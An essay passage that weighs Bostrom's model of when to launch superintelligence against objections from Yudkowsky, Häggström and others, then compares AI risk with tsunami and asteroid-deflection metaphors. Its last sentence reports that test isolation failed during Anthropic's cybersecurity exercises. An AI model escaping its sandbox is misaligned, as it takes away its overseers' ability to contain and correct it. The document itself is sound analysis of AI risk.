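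Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth, 73, minus its median age, a little over 30. With it, Bostrom supposes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, the rate for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. Dividing 1 by 0.0007 gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it increases average life expectancy when

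$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

In a reply to readers of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable" based on the paper's model. The model leaves out, among other things, that people may value their tenth century of life less than their next decade. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately.

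The 97% limit also depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 that people have left, the limit would be 33%. Another reader objected that the treatment might go only to the rich. If one person in ten received it and everyone else still had 40 years, the average would be 176 years and the limit would fall to 77%. If one in a hundred received it, the limit would be 25%.

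Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety research continues. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months, and the risk at launch is still 18.6%. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years. If people value future years of life less, discounting them at 3% a year, the best delay for a 20% starting risk rises to 2.6 years.

The eight-month delay is surprisingly short, because the same 20% risk and rate of progress gave a best delay of 71 years when the aim was to avoid extinction. The two calculations differ in what they count as background risk.

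| What people are trying to avoid | Background risk per year | Best delay | AI risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, with only natural background risk | 1 in 87,000 | 71 years | 0.01% |
| Extinction, with an assumed risk from other human causes | 1 in 1,000 | 29 years | 0.9% |
| Loss of years of life among people alive today (Bostrom) | 1 in 40 | 8 months | 18.6% |

Waiting a year lowers the risk of the launch from 20% to 18%, but the average person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, so their overall chance of survival is about the same either way. These ordinary deaths don't lead to human extinction, because children replace the people who die.

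The comparison with surgery therefore holds for individuals, who all have a fatal condition, but not for humanity, whose yearly risk of natural extinction is at least 2,000 times lower than the average person's yearly risk of death. Bostrom acknowledges in the paper's subtitle that his analysis is restricted to existing people. He told readers that he would not endorse this restricted view all things considered, but thinks it could be part of a more plausible one.

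In many versions of Bostrom's model, the best policy is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers could make safety progress fastest once they had the actual system to study. But competitive pressure might be strongest then, since a company would be holding back a finished and enormously valuable product. OpenAI's eleven days are a modest precedent for such a pause.

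### The Asteroid of Immortality

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who thinks superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, replied to Bostrom by posting a parable on X, the "Asteroid of Immortality". In the parable, as *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* describes it, AI is like an incoming asteroid, and the people who hope it will bring eternal life are reasoning like a cult rather than like a surgeon.

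Part of the disagreement is about benefits. A superintelligence that did what people wanted could plausibly extend lives through medical research, while an asteroid impact offers no such benefit, so surgery is the better comparison on this point. But surgeons can usually tell patients how many earlier patients survived an operation. There is no similar record for superintelligence, so the surgery comparison makes the risk sound much better understood than it is.

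The essay that describes the parable argues that Bostrom and Yudkowsky don't mainly disagree about the probability of catastrophe, since Bostrom's calculations cover probabilities from 1% to 99%. The probability still matters, because at 99% the best choice in Bostrom's basic timing model is to wait about 16 years if safety improves by a tenth each year, and never to launch if it doesn't improve. So someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky could accept the model and still oppose building superintelligence now.

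Yudkowsky wouldn't accept it, however, because he also objects to who bears the risk. Zvi's *AI #156 Part 2* quotes a reply in which Yudkowsky asks how selfish someone would have to be to consider 96% "an acceptable gamble to take with your neighbors' children's lives". He advises people who desperately want to avoid death to sign up for cryonics, which freezes their bodies in the hope that later technology can revive them. His advice challenges another of Bostrom's premises, that superintelligence is the only treatment available. Bostrom agrees that progress in cryonics or anti-ageing medicine would be a reason to wait longer, but says that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics and that progress against ageing has been slow.

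The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, and mostly counts their well-being while ignoring what else they care about, which may include humanity continuing after they die. Zvi passes on an especially awkward implication of giving future people no weight, which is that it would be worth making everyone infertile to give each living person one extra second of life.

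Even a little concern for future generations changes Bostrom's results. A reader of the forum version reran the basic timing model, assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come later. With a 20% starting risk that falls by a tenth each year, the delay rose from 8 months to 11 years. Average life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, but the risk of extinction at launch fell from 18.6% to about 6%.

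Another commenter defended Bostrom by citing research by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked about human extinction in the most straightforward way did not find it uniquely bad. Governments also spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations. This is good evidence that people don't give future generations equal weight, but the 10% calculation requires far less than that.

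Häggström's most serious objection is about consent. A surgeon has to ask the patient, but a few companies could launch superintelligence without asking the eight billion people it might kill. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should have to agree first, though not everyone, since requiring unanimity would amount to a ban. He suspects most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in return for a thousand years of life. Zvi reports that a majority of the people asked did set their limit below 1%.

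When Jan Kulveit, another critic, complained that the paper lets a social planner decide for the patient, Bostrom replied that analysing the trade-offs can help inform the choice, whoever makes it. This is a reasonable but partial answer. Doctors also analyse trade-offs, but they can't perform an operation without the patient's permission, even if they calculate that it would extend the patient's life. By Bostrom's own comparison, then, the 97% figure could at most be a reason to ask people for their consent. Lazar and colleagues had already asked in 2023 whether a democratic majority anywhere supported creating such systems.

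### Tsunamis, electricity and fire

People who think of AI as something that happens to them may never ask who should have consented to it. Officials and executives often describe it this way. In October 2026 Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, called AI "a slow-moving tsunami", according to The Irish Times' *‘A slow-moving tsunami’* (2026). She was talking about jobs and taxes, not extinction, and warned that AI could shift the economy from labour towards capital.

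The tsunami metaphor is reasonable for, say, the finance minister of a small country, who can't stop American or Chinese companies from developing AI but can prepare for its effects, just as a coastal town can build a sea wall. It is misleading for the governments of the countries where those companies operate, because they could regulate its development. Unlike the path of a tsunami, the economic effects of AI also depend on human decisions, such as how legislators tax labour and capital.

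Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has called AI "more profound than electricity or fire" (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by Google CEO Sundar Pichai*). His claim is about AI's importance and doesn't imply that nobody is in charge. Electricity may be a natural phenomenon, but companies build power stations, and engineers and governments set rules for wiring. People who start fires are answerable for the damage. Taken seriously, both comparisons would support holding AI companies responsible, but they also make it easy to forget that Google helps decide how quickly AI develops.

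Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, told a New York City Council hearing that "companies are being extremely reckless given the stakes", according to AFP's *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026). Whether or not they are being reckless, he is right to hold the companies responsible for the risk, and they can answer his accusation, whereas no one is responsible for a tsunami.

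Some executives also talk as though the pace of AI development is a choice. RNZ's *Why is everyone talking about AI and the end of the world?* (2026) reports that the head of one of the biggest AI companies called for development to slow down. The call makes sense only if people control the pace. The executive addressed it to the whole industry, which fits the example of the two companies, where neither wants to pause alone.

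This doesn't show that the speakers chose natural metaphors to avoid blame. People can also be responsible for much of the damage when the hazard is natural. After an earthquake and tsunami struck Japan in 2011, a parliamentary commission concluded that the Fukushima nuclear accident was man-made, because the operator and the regulators had failed to take basic precautions. An official who calls AI a tsunami should still have to explain what precautions they are taking.

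### Aiming an asteroid at the Earth

An asteroid impact could become a human choice only if people could steer asteroids. In *Dangers of asteroid deflection* (1994), the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that any technology able to push an asteroid off a collision course with Earth could also put a harmless asteroid on one. This problem, often called the deflection dilemma, is the closest parallel between asteroid risk and AI risk, because the same technology protects people and endangers them, and the size of the danger depends on who controls it.

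Natural asteroid impacts are so rare that even a small chance of someone misusing a deflection system could outweigh its benefit. Suppose a system would prevent every impact by an asteroid a kilometre across, which would otherwise happen once in 700,000 years. The system makes people safer only if the chance of someone using it to cause such an impact is below 1 in 700,000 a year. If the chance were 1 in 10,000 a year, these impacts would be 70 times as frequent as they are in nature. It is hard to see how anyone could guarantee that governments would behave well enough for long enough to keep the chance below 1 in 700,000.

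Misuse of asteroid deflection seems unlikely. To hit the Earth with an asteroid that was going to miss by 100 Earth radii, an attacker would need a push about a hundred times stronger than the one that turns a direct hit into a miss, and would have to aim it accurately. Other countries would have years to notice and push the asteroid back. The impact could also ruin the attacker's own harvests, and a government able to do this would probably have nuclear weapons, which are much faster.

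Sagan and Ostro warned mainly against deploying a deflection system before anyone had found an asteroid that required one. Astronomers can search for dangerous asteroids in the meantime, because telescopes can't push a harmless one toward Earth. For large asteroids, the search is likely to give enough warning to build the system later.

The safe part of AI is harder to separate from the dangerous part. A system that finds software flaws helps owners repair them and criminals exploit them. Developers of asteroid deflection could wait for a threat to appear before building the technology, but AI developers can't, because the technology is the source of the danger. They can study weaker systems first, but if Bostrom is right that safety research will progress fastest on the most capable system, some of the most useful work can't begin until that system exists.

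People who build a risky technology can at least choose where to test it. NASA's test on the asteroid Dimorphos changed only its small orbit around a larger asteroid, so the test created no new danger. AI developers similarly try to limit the danger by testing models on isolated computers, but the isolation can fail, as it did in Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises.
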